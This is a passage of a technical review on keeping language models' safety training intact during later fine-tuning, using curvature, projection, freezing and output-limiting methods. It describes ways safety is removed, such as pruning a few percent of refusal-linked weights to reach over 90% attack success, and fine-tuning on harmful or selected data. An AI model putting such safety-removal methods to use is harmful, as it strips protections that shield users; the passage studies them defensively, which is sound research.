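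This method predicted the results of retraining an image classifier with roughly 2 million weights about as well as EK-FAC did, and slightly better when the training sets were small. It did worse than EK-FAC when fine-tuning Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the model's weights. They also ran the method on Pythia-2.8B, where it linked words to their translations, but they didn't check those results by retraining. The objection to the Hessian is sound in principle, but the alternative has not yet outperformed EK-FAC on a language model.

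### The largest models tested

EK-FAC's use on models with up to 52 billion weights shows that developers can afford it at that size. Most tests of its accuracy, or of the assumptions behind it, used much smaller models:

| Finding | Largest model tested |
|---|---|
| More exact curvature gives better influence scores | Under 10,000 weights |
| K-FAC projection works nearly as well as exact projection | LeNet-5, about 60,000 weights |
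| Sampling matches EK-FAC at predicting retraining | Image classifier, about 2 million weights |
| Training works well without interactions between layers | 150 million weights |
| Thirty times more data barely changes the eigenvalues | Pythia-160M |
| Interactions between layers are strong | 1.3 billion weights, or 0.6 billion if noise affected the larger test |
| K-FAC's scale differs between layers and heads | LLaVA-v1.5 7B |
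| Sharpness along an update predicts a good data mix | OLMo-2 7B |
| The Hessian has large negative eigenvalues | 120 billion weights |

A more direct test of K-FAC, practical for large models, is to compare its estimate for a finished update d with the exact ½dᵀGd. The difference is the error from approximating G too coarsely, measured on a change that training actually made. Comparing the exact value with the measured divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the same reference data would show the error in the quadratic estimate itself.

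## Why protection measured before training can fail during it

Most of the penalties and projections described so far measure curvature once, on the original model, and then rely on that measurement for hundreds or thousands of updates. Springer and colleagues argue that this is not enough to preserve safety during later training, because gradient descent starts to change the weights that matter for safety even if its first steps avoid them. Their theorems apply to any behaviour with reference data, so safety training could erode general abilities in the same way.

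### The instability condition

Let F be the Fisher information measured on safety data, and P the projection onto its k sharpest directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights, and H_ft the Hessian of that loss. The instability condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the k sharpest directions each have a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all other directions add up to at most a small number ε.
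- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient hardly points into the sharp directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards the sharp directions once the weights start to move, so ‖F^½PH_ft g‖ ≥ γ.

The third part comes from expanding the path that training takes. Suppose the steps are infinitely small, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights then move by

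θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)H_ft g + terms of order t³,

where θ* are the original weights. The first term is a straight line along the initial gradient, and the second is the bend in the path. Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly harmless but puts no limit on the second.

Springer and colleagues prove one theorem about the cost of entering the sharp directions and another about how fast training enters them. The cost theorem restates the second-order estimate as a lower bound:

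safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖² − terms of order ‖θ(t) − θ*‖³.

The drift theorem is

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − √λ_max εt − terms of order t³,

where λ_max is the largest curvature. Squaring the drift gives their main result, that safety loss grows at least as fast as λγ²t⁴ early in training.

### A drift from zero

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this protection can fail. Both weights start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy and the safety loss is 50y², so only y affects safety, and the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along y.

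At the start, the fine-tuning loss has a slope of −1 along x and zero along y, so the first step raises only x. But the slope along y is −x, so training starts to raise y as soon as x is positive. Since x grows roughly as t, y grows as t²/2. The safety loss rises from 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

Springer and colleagues use this law to explain why safety can seem to fail suddenly. The damage grows smoothly, but at first it is too small to notice. Direct overlap initially does more harm than the drift. If the fine-tuning loss were −x − 0.1y, y would grow as 0.1t and the safety loss would be 0.005 at t = 0.1, four times as high as with the drift. The two safety losses would be equal at t = 0.2, and after that the drift would do more damage.

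### Problems with the proof

The factor λ in the main result is redundant because the formal definition of γ already includes curvature through F^½. In the example, γ is √100 × 1 = 10, and the theorems give γ²t⁴/8 = 12.5t⁴, which matches the results above. Multiplying by λ = 100 would make the prediction 100 times too high. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴ and no λ, so the error is in the statement of the result and does not affect the argument.

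The leftover terms are a more serious problem. The weights move a distance proportional to t, so the error in the cost theorem is of order t³. For small t, this is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative exactly where the law is supposed to hold.

A small change to the example shows that the law can fail. If the safety loss is 50(y − x²/2)², its curvature at the starting point is the same as before, and all three parts of the condition hold with the same γ. But the safe region is now a curved valley, and training happens to follow it because x grows as t and y grows as t²/2. At t = 0.2, the safety loss is about 0.000002 instead of 0.02.

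In this version the sharp direction rotates as x grows. Springer and colleagues allow for rotation in an appendix, where their law holds only if the drift outweighs the rotation, and the valley doesn't meet that requirement. In the main text, they describe rotation as adding only constant-factor and lower-order corrections, but the correction in the appendix grows as t², as the drift does. The condition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that safety degrades, because the outcome depends on which of the two effects is larger.

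### Whether projection stops the drift

Both theorems describe unconstrained training. In the first example, removing the y part of every gradient keeps y at zero, and the safety loss never rises. CrispEdit projects every update in this way, and so does the method Niu and colleagues used for safety training. The drift theorem is a good argument against checking only whether the first gradient is safe, but not against projecting every update.

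The case against repeated projection depends on rotation, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge when they exempt projections that are continuously updated. In the curved valley, a projection that always removes the y part holds y at zero while x grows, so the weights leave the valley. The table gives the safety loss at t = 0.2:

| Safety loss | No projection | Fixed projection at every step | Continuously updated projection |
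|---|---|---|---|
| 50y² | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 50(y − x²/2)² | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the valley, the fixed projection does far more harm than no projection. This case is extreme, but it shows that a method that looks perfectly safe when judged by the starting curvature can still cause damage.

To protect safety during later training, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a projection matrix once from the aligned model's activations on harmful prompts, then multiplies every weight update by it. In principle, activation constraints can avoid the problem of rotation. If no update changes the first layer's outputs on those prompts, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the model. This works only if the constraint is exact and covers every layer that training changes. Otherwise, small changes in early layers alter the inputs to later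 ones, and the stored projection no longer matches them.

There is little direct evidence about how much the sharp directions rotate in language models. Bach and colleagues compared loss surfaces for harmful content, and these suggest little rotation but cover only two directions. For general abilities, the evidence is indirect. Niu and colleagues kept the same activation-based projection throughout safety training without harming Llama's mathematics accuracy, so any rotation was evidently too small to affect it.

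### What the experiments on safety loss tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much safety each model lost during this later training. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
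| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
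| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but in its own results LLaMA's score did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics.

To predict the damage, they computed an overlap score for each finished model. They compressed the change in each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection, then multiplied a Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers on both sides by the compressed change. The result is twice the second-order estimate, in compressed form. With full fine-tuning, the score was much higher for the harmful and bad-advice datasets than for the three ordinary ones. But the selected Alpaca instructions did serious damage even though their scores were close to those of harmless data. The score also did not predict all the serious damage from ordinary data, since full fine-tuning on mathematics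 problems raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix less relevant. They also suspect that curvature coupling is stronger with LoRA.

The overlap score also grows with the size of the update, so a dataset that moves the weights further will score higher even if its direction is no more dangerous. Dividing the score by the update's squared length would separate the two effects. Computing the score requires the finished weight change, even though Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance. Once training is finished, a developer could test the model's refusals instead.

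The score uses the original model's curvature and the total weight change, so it can't show whether the training path was bending. The fourth-power law needs a separate test, but the appendices contain no measurement of safety loss against training time, only proofs, training details, and more plots of eigenvalues and overlap scores.

Such a test looks feasible, although Springer and colleagues call the necessary curvature analysis computationally prohibitive. γ depends on H_ft only through the product v = H_ft g, which takes about as much compute as a few gradients. Granziol and Juarev computed products like this for much larger models. A second product gives vᵀFv, which is close to γ² if most of the curvature lies in the sharp directions. Researchers could then run plain gradient descent with small steps and record how far the outputs on safety data diverge from the original model's. On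 a plot with logarithmic axes, the drift would appear as a slope of 4, and direct overlap as a slope of 2. Ordinary fine-tuning uses Adam and small batches, which would need a separate test because the theorems don't cover them.

### How far the starting curvature holds

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the second-order estimate with what happened during fine-tuning. They trained models with 60 million weights on general text, fine-tuned them on code, and measured the rise in loss on general text. This tests how well models retain general ability during specialisation, not during safety training.

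The estimate from the starting curvature was close to the measured loss at small fine-tuning learning rates, but increasingly too high at larger ones. It was also less accurate for models with more pretraining. It generally overstated the damage, so a developer could use it as a rough upper limit.

That is reassuring for ordinary fine-tuning but less so for projection. In the curved valley at t = 0.2, the estimate for unconstrained training is 0.02 and the actual loss is almost zero, so the estimate is too high, like those of Watts and colleagues. With a fixed projection, the estimate is zero and the actual loss is 0.02. A method that steers training towards the directions with the lowest estimates will tend to select directions where the estimates are too low. Researchers would have to check the estimate on projected updates too.

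Another result concerns fine-tuned behaviour that later training erases. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-70M on mixtures with different shares of pretraining data, then returned it to pretraining data alone. At each step of this second phase, it split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a part from the slope and a part from curvature:

change ≈ −η g_ftᵀg_pre + ½η² g_preᵀH_ft g_pre,

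where η is the learning rate, g_ft is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and g_pre is the gradient of the pretraining loss. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero, but the second can still be positive.

The curvature term became more important as the share of fine-tuning data in the mixture rose. Later training can therefore erase a behaviour even when the gradients do not conflict, so methods that remove only conflicting gradients can fail to protect it. The experiment studied fine-tuned behaviour in general, but it is relevant to safety during later training.

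This finding supports only part of Springer and colleagues' theory, because a large step along a sharp direction can raise the loss even if the path is straight. How much of the increase comes from curvature and how much from slope also depends on step size. Moving 0.1 from a minimum along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5. In a single step, the whole increase comes from the curvature term. In ten equal steps, only 0.05 does, and the other 0.45 comes from the slope that builds up along the way.

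### Basins and cliffs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, measured how benchmark scores change when the weights move much further. They added random noise to three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. They call the region of stable scores a basin. The safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

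Along the worst direction they could find, every score collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, so no basin was visible. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. They took three finished updates to Qwen2.5-7B and moved the model further in the direction of each. An official update, trained on data similar to the original, gave a wide basin. One pass through the Alpaca instructions gave a narrower one. With an update from ten steps on harmful examples, the model quickly lost all its abilities because it answered everything with phrases like "Sure, here is".

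These plots help explain why random noise is a poor test of whether fine-tuning will be safe. They are weaker evidence about curvature, because a benchmark score can stay constant while the loss rises. For example, a model may keep refusing until a compliant answer becomes slightly more likely than a refusal, and then its score drops abruptly.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, even in the worst direction. It applies to a smoothed model, whose score is an average over random noise of size σ in every weight. If scores range from 0 to 1, a move of total length D changes the average by at most

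D / (√(2π) σ).

The estimated σ for safety in Qwen2.5-7B is 0.003. The limit then reaches 1 once D exceeds 0.0075, so it guarantees nothing beyond that distance. A first Adam step with a learning rate of 0.00001 moves the weights a distance of about 0.9, over a hundred times too far. Training can reportedly make basins five times as wide, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover the first step. By contrast, random noise of size 0.003 moves the weights a distance of about 250 with little effect on safety. Distance is therefore almost useless for predicting damage unless the direction is also known.

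### Which measurements predict forgetting

If curvature at the start were a reliable guide, weighting the weight change by Fisher information should predict forgetting well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, included such a measure when they compared possible predictors. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify clothing. They then continued training on the digits alone, using various methods and labels, and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 is perfect:

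| Measure | Share explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Divergence from old to new outputs, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Divergence from new to old outputs, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The Fisher information was measured on inputs from the old task, which should have given it an advantage. Yet it did no better than the spectral norm, which measures the largest stretch a weight change can produce and uses no data. However, the network trained until it converged, which probably took it well beyond the region where a quadratic estimate is accurate. The comparison is therefore evidence against relying on the starting curvature in long training runs, but not in short ones.

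Shenfeld and colleagues also tested output divergence on language models with 3 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Output divergence explained 71% of the variation in how much the models lost other abilities. They did not report a Fisher-weighted measure for these models. These tests, too, concern general abilities during specialisation.

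Surprisingly, changes on the new task predict forgetting on the old one, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't fully explain why. The relationship may be less useful for safety training, which aims to change the model's answers to harmful requests. A model that goes from complying to refusing must diverge a lot from the original model on those requests, even if it forgets nothing else.

### Recomputing the curvature

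Updating the protected directions during training deals with rotation directly. In the curved valley, a fixed projection produces a safety loss of 12.5 when x reaches 1. Measuring the sharp direction at ten evenly spaced points, including the start, reduces this to 0.125. The remaining damage occurs because the model moves in a straight line between measurements while the valley curves. This damage accumulates because each new projection protects the model in its current state, including any earlier damage.

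In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested recomputing curvature to protect safety during later training. They used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Before training on the first subject, their method computes an empirical Fisher matrix from 500 safety examples, which include harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. It then removes that matrix's sharp directions from each task gradient. After each subject, it computes a new Fisher matrix and merges the new sharp directions with the old ones.

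The safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, started at 91.4 and fell to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA. The full method kept it at 85.2, compared with 80.1 without recomputation. Updating the directions helped, but the original ones still provided most of the protection after three rounds of training. Recomputation did not make up for the weakness of EWC, which reached only 52.1 with new Fisher values for each subject.

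Guo and colleagues also measured the rotation. The cosine between the old and new sets of sharp directions was at least 0.87 from one stage to the next, and 0.82 from start to finish. They treat the directions as stable, but a cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees. If a single sharp direction turned that far, a fixed projection would allow movement along a direction with a third of the original curvature.

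Some of this rotation may come from LoRA. As with EWC, if the Fisher matrix is measured while one of LoRA's two matrices is still zero, it shows no curvature for the other, so the first projection leaves the other free to change. Measuring again after training has begun would correct this, even if the curvature in the full weights had not rotated.

The added computation was modest for a model of this size. On two A100 GPUs, finding the sharp directions took about 12 minutes per subject, and projection made each training step 18% slower. Ikram and colleagues, working with a small image network, recomputed the directions whenever the weights had moved far enough. Doing the same within each subject would take more computation but track the rotation more closely.

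### Shorter paths and flatter starting points

A developer can also keep training within the region where the original measurement is still accurate. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) studied the safety of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B during later training on ordinary instructions. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without hurting performance on the new task. The study identified unsafe answers by searching for keywords, which is a crude test because an answer can avoid the usual refusal phrases without being harmful.

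This is hard to reconcile with the view that serious safety loss is unavoidable, but it is consistent with the theorems, which allow the unavoidable loss to be very small. A curvature method therefore also needs to be compared with a well-tuned baseline, since part of its apparent benefit could come from making the updates smaller.

Kwak and colleagues also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training, which keeps the model closer to its original weights. They report that this outperformed methods that need extra safety data. But in the first two-weight example, stopping early works better than averaging. Training until t = 0.2 and then going halfway back to the original weights leaves x at about 0.1 and the safety loss at 0.005. Stopping at t = 0.1 gives the same x with a safety loss of only 0.00125, because the path has had less time to bend.

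Smaller steps alone would not prevent this drift, because the theorem already assumes infinitely small ones. With the same total training, a lower learning rate reduces overshooting and noise, but the model still follows the same curved path. The drift shrinks only if the model trains for less time overall or follows a different path.

Watts and colleagues instead change the weights from which fine-tuning starts. They use sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each training gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. This favours weights that can change without raising the loss much. When their 60-million-weight models learned code, general-text loss rose by about 0.1 instead of 0.5 at the same fine-tuning loss, an 80% reduction. They then applied the method to a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model for the last 50 billion tokens of training before fine-tuning. The model lost 31%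 less general ability when fine-tuned on mathematics, but there was no improvement with music data.

The method can be used without knowing in advance what fine-tuning will change. It can also be combined with a penalty, since EWC balanced learning and forgetting better when it started from one of these flatter models. But it requires access to the final stage of pretraining and roughly doubles the computation for each step there. Watts and colleagues did not test it with safety training.

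### Limiting changes in the outputs

A developer can avoid relying on curvature measured before training by comparing the model's current outputs with its original ones on reference data throughout training. In the curved valley, the quantity to control is y − x²/2, so a penalty on it remains correct however far the sharp direction rotates. Replay with stored logits, which Alssum and colleagues found very effective at preserving refusals, works the same way.

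Guo and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to their projection, which raised the safety score from 82.4 to 83.7. The projection had already prevented most of the damage, so the small gain doesn't show that output limits are weak. Their penalty compares the model with its version from the previous stage instead of the original, so small losses can build up from one subject to the next without the penalty ever becoming large. Comparing it with the original model's outputs would prevent that.

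Training a model on its own answers can also limit how far its outputs change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damaged other abilities less than supervised training did when both performed equally well on the new task, even without a penalty on divergence. They traced the difference to reinforcement learning's use of answers the model had written itself. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well, while an offline method that also used incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. In the small network, supervised training did best of all when they chose labels as close as possible to the original outputs. These findings fit the result of Fu and colleagues, whose safety training on self-generated answers left reasoning almost intact.

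Output limits take more compute than a stored penalty because the model has to process reference examples during training. Their main advantage is that they measure the damage directly, so a developer can set a limit and see at once when training exceeds it. Curvature can still help by steering updates away from harmful directions between these checks.

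## Whether curvature protects the behaviours that matter

Even an exact curvature matrix, updated throughout training, protects only the average loss on the reference data. A behaviour that appears in few reference examples has little effect on that average, however important it is.

### What averaging hides

The curvature of a dataset's loss is the mean of the curvatures on its examples. Suppose a direction has curvature 100 on 0.1% of the examples and zero on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction has curvature 1 on every example, so it looks ten times as sharp. The table shows the result of moving 0.3 along each:

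| Direction | Average curvature | Rise in average loss | Rise on the examples that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by 0.1% of examples | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 4.5 |
| Used by all examples | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A rise of 4.5 in loss makes the right answer 90 times less likely, but a developer watching the reference loss would see a rise of less than 0.005.

The average loss does rise as little as estimated, but many such directions can add up. Suppose a model has 90 directions that affect every example, each with curvature 1, and 100 directions that each affect a different 0.1% of examples and have an average curvature of 0.1 over all examples. The total curvature is 100, so a projection with a 90% threshold protects the 90 shared directions and leaves the other 100 free. Moving 0.3 along every free direction ruins the model's answers on a tenth of the examples.

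K-FAC can make the problem much worse because it underestimates the curvature of mechanisms that are rarely active. Here it could estimate 0.0001 instead of 0.1.

### Deleting the flat parts of a model

Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested what a model's flat directions do by deleting them from OLMo-2 7B. They wanted to stop the model from reciting memorised text, and they also measured the side effects on its general abilities. The experiment involved no safety training.

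They propose that each memorised text is sharp in its own direction, which looks flat after averaging over millions of tokens. This would explain why they delete flat directions even though earlier research had associated memorised examples with sharp curvature. They describe the directions as largely cancelling out, but Fisher curvature is never negative, so averaging dilutes it instead. The effect on the ranking is the same. Their measurements fit this explanation. At one layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

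To edit the model, they rotated each weight matrix into K-FAC's eigenvectors, as CrispEdit does with gradients. They kept the sharpest components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three multilayer-perceptron matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept:

| Kind of task | Score kept |
|---|---|
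| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The ranges cover selected benchmarks, and some other results were worse. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so the model kept 40% of its score. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

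Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the relation between companies and their chief executives, but changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by a proxy for frequency from an earlier OLMo model, so the trend is approximate.

The averaging problem predicts this result for facts, but whether it explains the arithmetic result is less clear. A model might store individual sums, each of them rare, or it might have a precise general mechanism that happens to look flat. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate. Measuring curvature along the deleted components on arithmetic problems alone would help settle the question. If the components were sharp on those problems, averaging had hidden their sharpness. If they were flat, the quadratic estimate itself had failed,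 because deleting a component can be too large a change for the estimate to remain accurate.

### Why CrispEdit kept its mathematics score

CrispEdit also changed weights in flat directions. Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which contains little step-by-step arithmetic, as reference data. If flat directions support arithmetic, training in them should have risked damaging it, but the model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.5% to between 74.0% and 76.5%.

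The difference is most likely because deleting a weight component is a much larger change than training usually makes. Deletion moves a component by its entire size, and under the second-order estimate, moving it by 5% of its size would do only 0.25% as much damage. Deletion also removes whatever the component contributed, while training on new facts doesn't specifically favour changes that harm arithmetic. However, CrispEdit's learning rate of 0.0005 is high for fine-tuning with Adam, so its changes may not have been tiny.

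The drop in GSM8K score after plain fine-tuning was probably part of a general breakdown in fluency, and Wikipedia text is good reference data for preventing such a breakdown. CrispEdit may have preserved the mathematics score by keeping the model fluent, without specifically protecting arithmetic.

The thresholds also differ, but this probably matters less. Merullo and colleagues deleted the directions that held the last 40% of the curvature and kept those that held the first 60%. CrispEdit normally trained in the directions that held the last 10% to 30%, but on one dataset it also preserved GSM8K performance at the 60% threshold.

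The choice of layers is harder to rule out. CrispEdit trained a different matrix in layers 19 to 23 of a different model. Merullo and colleagues chose their layers by searching for those where deletion best suppressed memorised text, and flat directions may also matter most in those layers.

To separate these explanations, researchers could shrink the components that Merullo and colleagues deleted, using reductions of 10%, 30% and 100%, and compare the results with weight changes from training that have the same norm and are in the same layers. If the size of the change is the main reason, the damage should grow roughly with the square of the reduction. They should also test rare facts, which CrispEdit's general benchmarks hardly measure.

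### Whether safety has weights of its own

Refusals are rare in general text, so curvature measured on such text will mostly not reflect the parameters that refusals depend on. A developer can fix this by measuring curvature on refusals instead. But curvature can separate safety from general ability only if the two depend on at least partly different weights or directions in parameter space.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by

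|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where w is the weight and L is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions.

When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, the model lost its safety behaviour, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The weights that matter most for refusing therefore also matter for ordinary language. They then excluded the weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting the remaining high-refusal weights, less than 3% of the model, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

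This suggests an obvious defence, which is to freeze the important weights. Wei and colleagues tested it as protection for safety during later training. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on harmless instructions. The table shows attack success in per cent:

| Weights frozen | 10 instructions | 50 instructions | 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
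| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped only when training was very short. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The earlier example of two weights shows how easily this could happen. If one weight is frozen, training can still change their sum, and therefore the output, by changing the other.

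Their score may also be wrong for this purpose, because it predicts the effect of deleting a weight rather than changing it slightly. A weight of 0.001 with a slope of 10 scores 0.01, and a weight of 1 with a slope of 0.1 scores 0.1. If fine-tuning moves both by 0.01, the low-scoring weight changes the loss by 0.1 and the high-scoring one by only 0.001.

Kim and colleagues, who scored weights by their gradients alone, had more success with freezing. They also tested safety during later training, using a safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights cut average attack success from 53.8% to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4% respectively. Freezing 10% in their rotated coordinates cut it to 14.7%. The different scoring methods may partly explain why these results differ from those of Wei and colleagues, but the training data and attacks also differed.

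Kim and colleagues' comparison with SN-Tune, an existing method that freezes neurons identified as important for safety, provides evidence against freezing. On all six models they tested, attack success was higher with SN-Tune than with plain fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with plain fine-tuning. They chose a learning rate for each method separately, which could account for some of that gap. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing as effective for baseline safety but restrictive for learning new tasks. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that freezing can work but depends heavily on how developers choose the weights.

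### Whether safety has directions of its own

Safety might still occupy separate directions even if it shares individual weights with other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models, aiming to protect safety during later training. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions.

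Harmful training did not use these directions more than mathematics training did, as it should have if they were specific to safety. Both updates had about as much of their squared length in these directions as in random ones. But for both kinds of training, movement in these directions had more effect than equally large movement elsewhere, making the mathematics model better at mathematics and the harmful model more harmful.

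Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the directions from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. They then compared the main directions of the updates and found the most overlap between mathematics training and harmful training. They conclude that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limitations.

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiments tested. The directions came from weight changes, not curvature, and a large weight change may have little effect on refusals. The projection also acted on only one side of each weight matrix, whereas CrispEdit defines a direction by an input pattern and an output pattern together. If a layer produces similar outputs for mathematics and refusals but receives different inputs, a two-sided projection might separate them where a one-sided projection can't.

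Their test of activations has a similar limit. Harmful and harmless prompts activated largely the same dominant directions. Yet Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers that distinguished the two kinds of prompt with over 95% accuracy in more than half of the attention heads they tried. The distinguishing information may lie in directions that account for little of the total activation, in which case a method that uses only the largest directions would miss it.

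Safety training can also preserve general ability without complete separation, as long as it has enough free directions to learn in. The projection that Niu and colleagues used left enough for both of their models to become much safer, although it protected only a few abilities.

### What the theory of trade-offs adds

Chen and colleagues, in their theory of safety-capability trade-offs, bound the losses on both sides when a developer fine-tunes an aligned model while penalising the loss on substitute safety data. Their bound on the new task's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible value, is

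excess loss ≤ λ Σₓ D(x) KL(s(x) ‖ t(x)).

Here λ is the penalty's strength, D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data, and the sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. The last factor is the divergence between the safety data's answers, s, and the task data's answers, t. If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and there is no trade-off.

The assumptions make this result less useful for predicting side effects, which arise because different prompts share weights. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives perfect task answers to task prompts and perfect safety answers to all others, and assumes that some setting of the weights produces such a model. That model could learn to refuse harmful requests without any effect on its arithmetic. The theory leaves out weight sharing and instead describes conflicts between the answers in two datasets,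 such as when one contains an answer to a borderline medical question and the other contains a refusal.

Chen and colleagues also study training that keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. Safety loss can then rise by at most Lε, where L limits how steeply it can change in any direction. Because L has to cover the worst direction, the bound treats every direction as if it were sharp. In the first two-weight example, a distance limit would let both weights move equally far, although moving one does ten thousand times as much damage as moving the other. In the experiments, this caution meant that the distance limit held back learning more than the penalty on safety loss did.

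The matching bound on the new task holds only if the distance limit leaves room for a full gradient step, but the paper omits this condition. The improvement the bound guarantees does not depend on ε, which can't be right when ε is very small. For example, if the task loss is ½(θ − 1)² and training starts at θ = 0, the bound implies a final loss of zero, but a model that may move only 0.1 can't get below 0.405.

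### Choosing the reference data

The theoretical bound on lost safety grows as the prompts and answers in the substitute reference data differ more from those in the original data. Differences in the answers matter less for curvature, because the true Fisher information doesn't use the original answers as labels. The answer text still matters because it forms part of the context for the model's predictions.

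For rare behaviours, developers can change the proportions. If examples of the behaviour used by 0.1% of the reference data instead made up 5% of it, the average curvature of its direction would rise from 0.1 to 5. More generally, the developer can measure a separate curvature matrix G_c for each behaviour c and combine them with chosen weights:

G = Σ_c w_c G_c.

The weights w_c then reflect how much each behaviour matters, rather than how often it occurs in a convenient text collection. A stricter option is to find the sharp directions for each behaviour separately and protect all of them. Both options leave fewer directions for safety training, as happened when Niu and colleagues added reference data.

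Reweighting works only for behaviours the developer has thought to include. Replay preserved refusals well for Alssum and colleagues, but it has the same weakness because it also compares outputs only on chosen examples.

Averaging also happens within a single answer. A refusal may run to 100 tokens, but the first two largely decide whether the model refuses. If those two have curvature 5 along some direction and the others have none, the average over the answer is again 0.1. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by making a second version of their safety data with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry".

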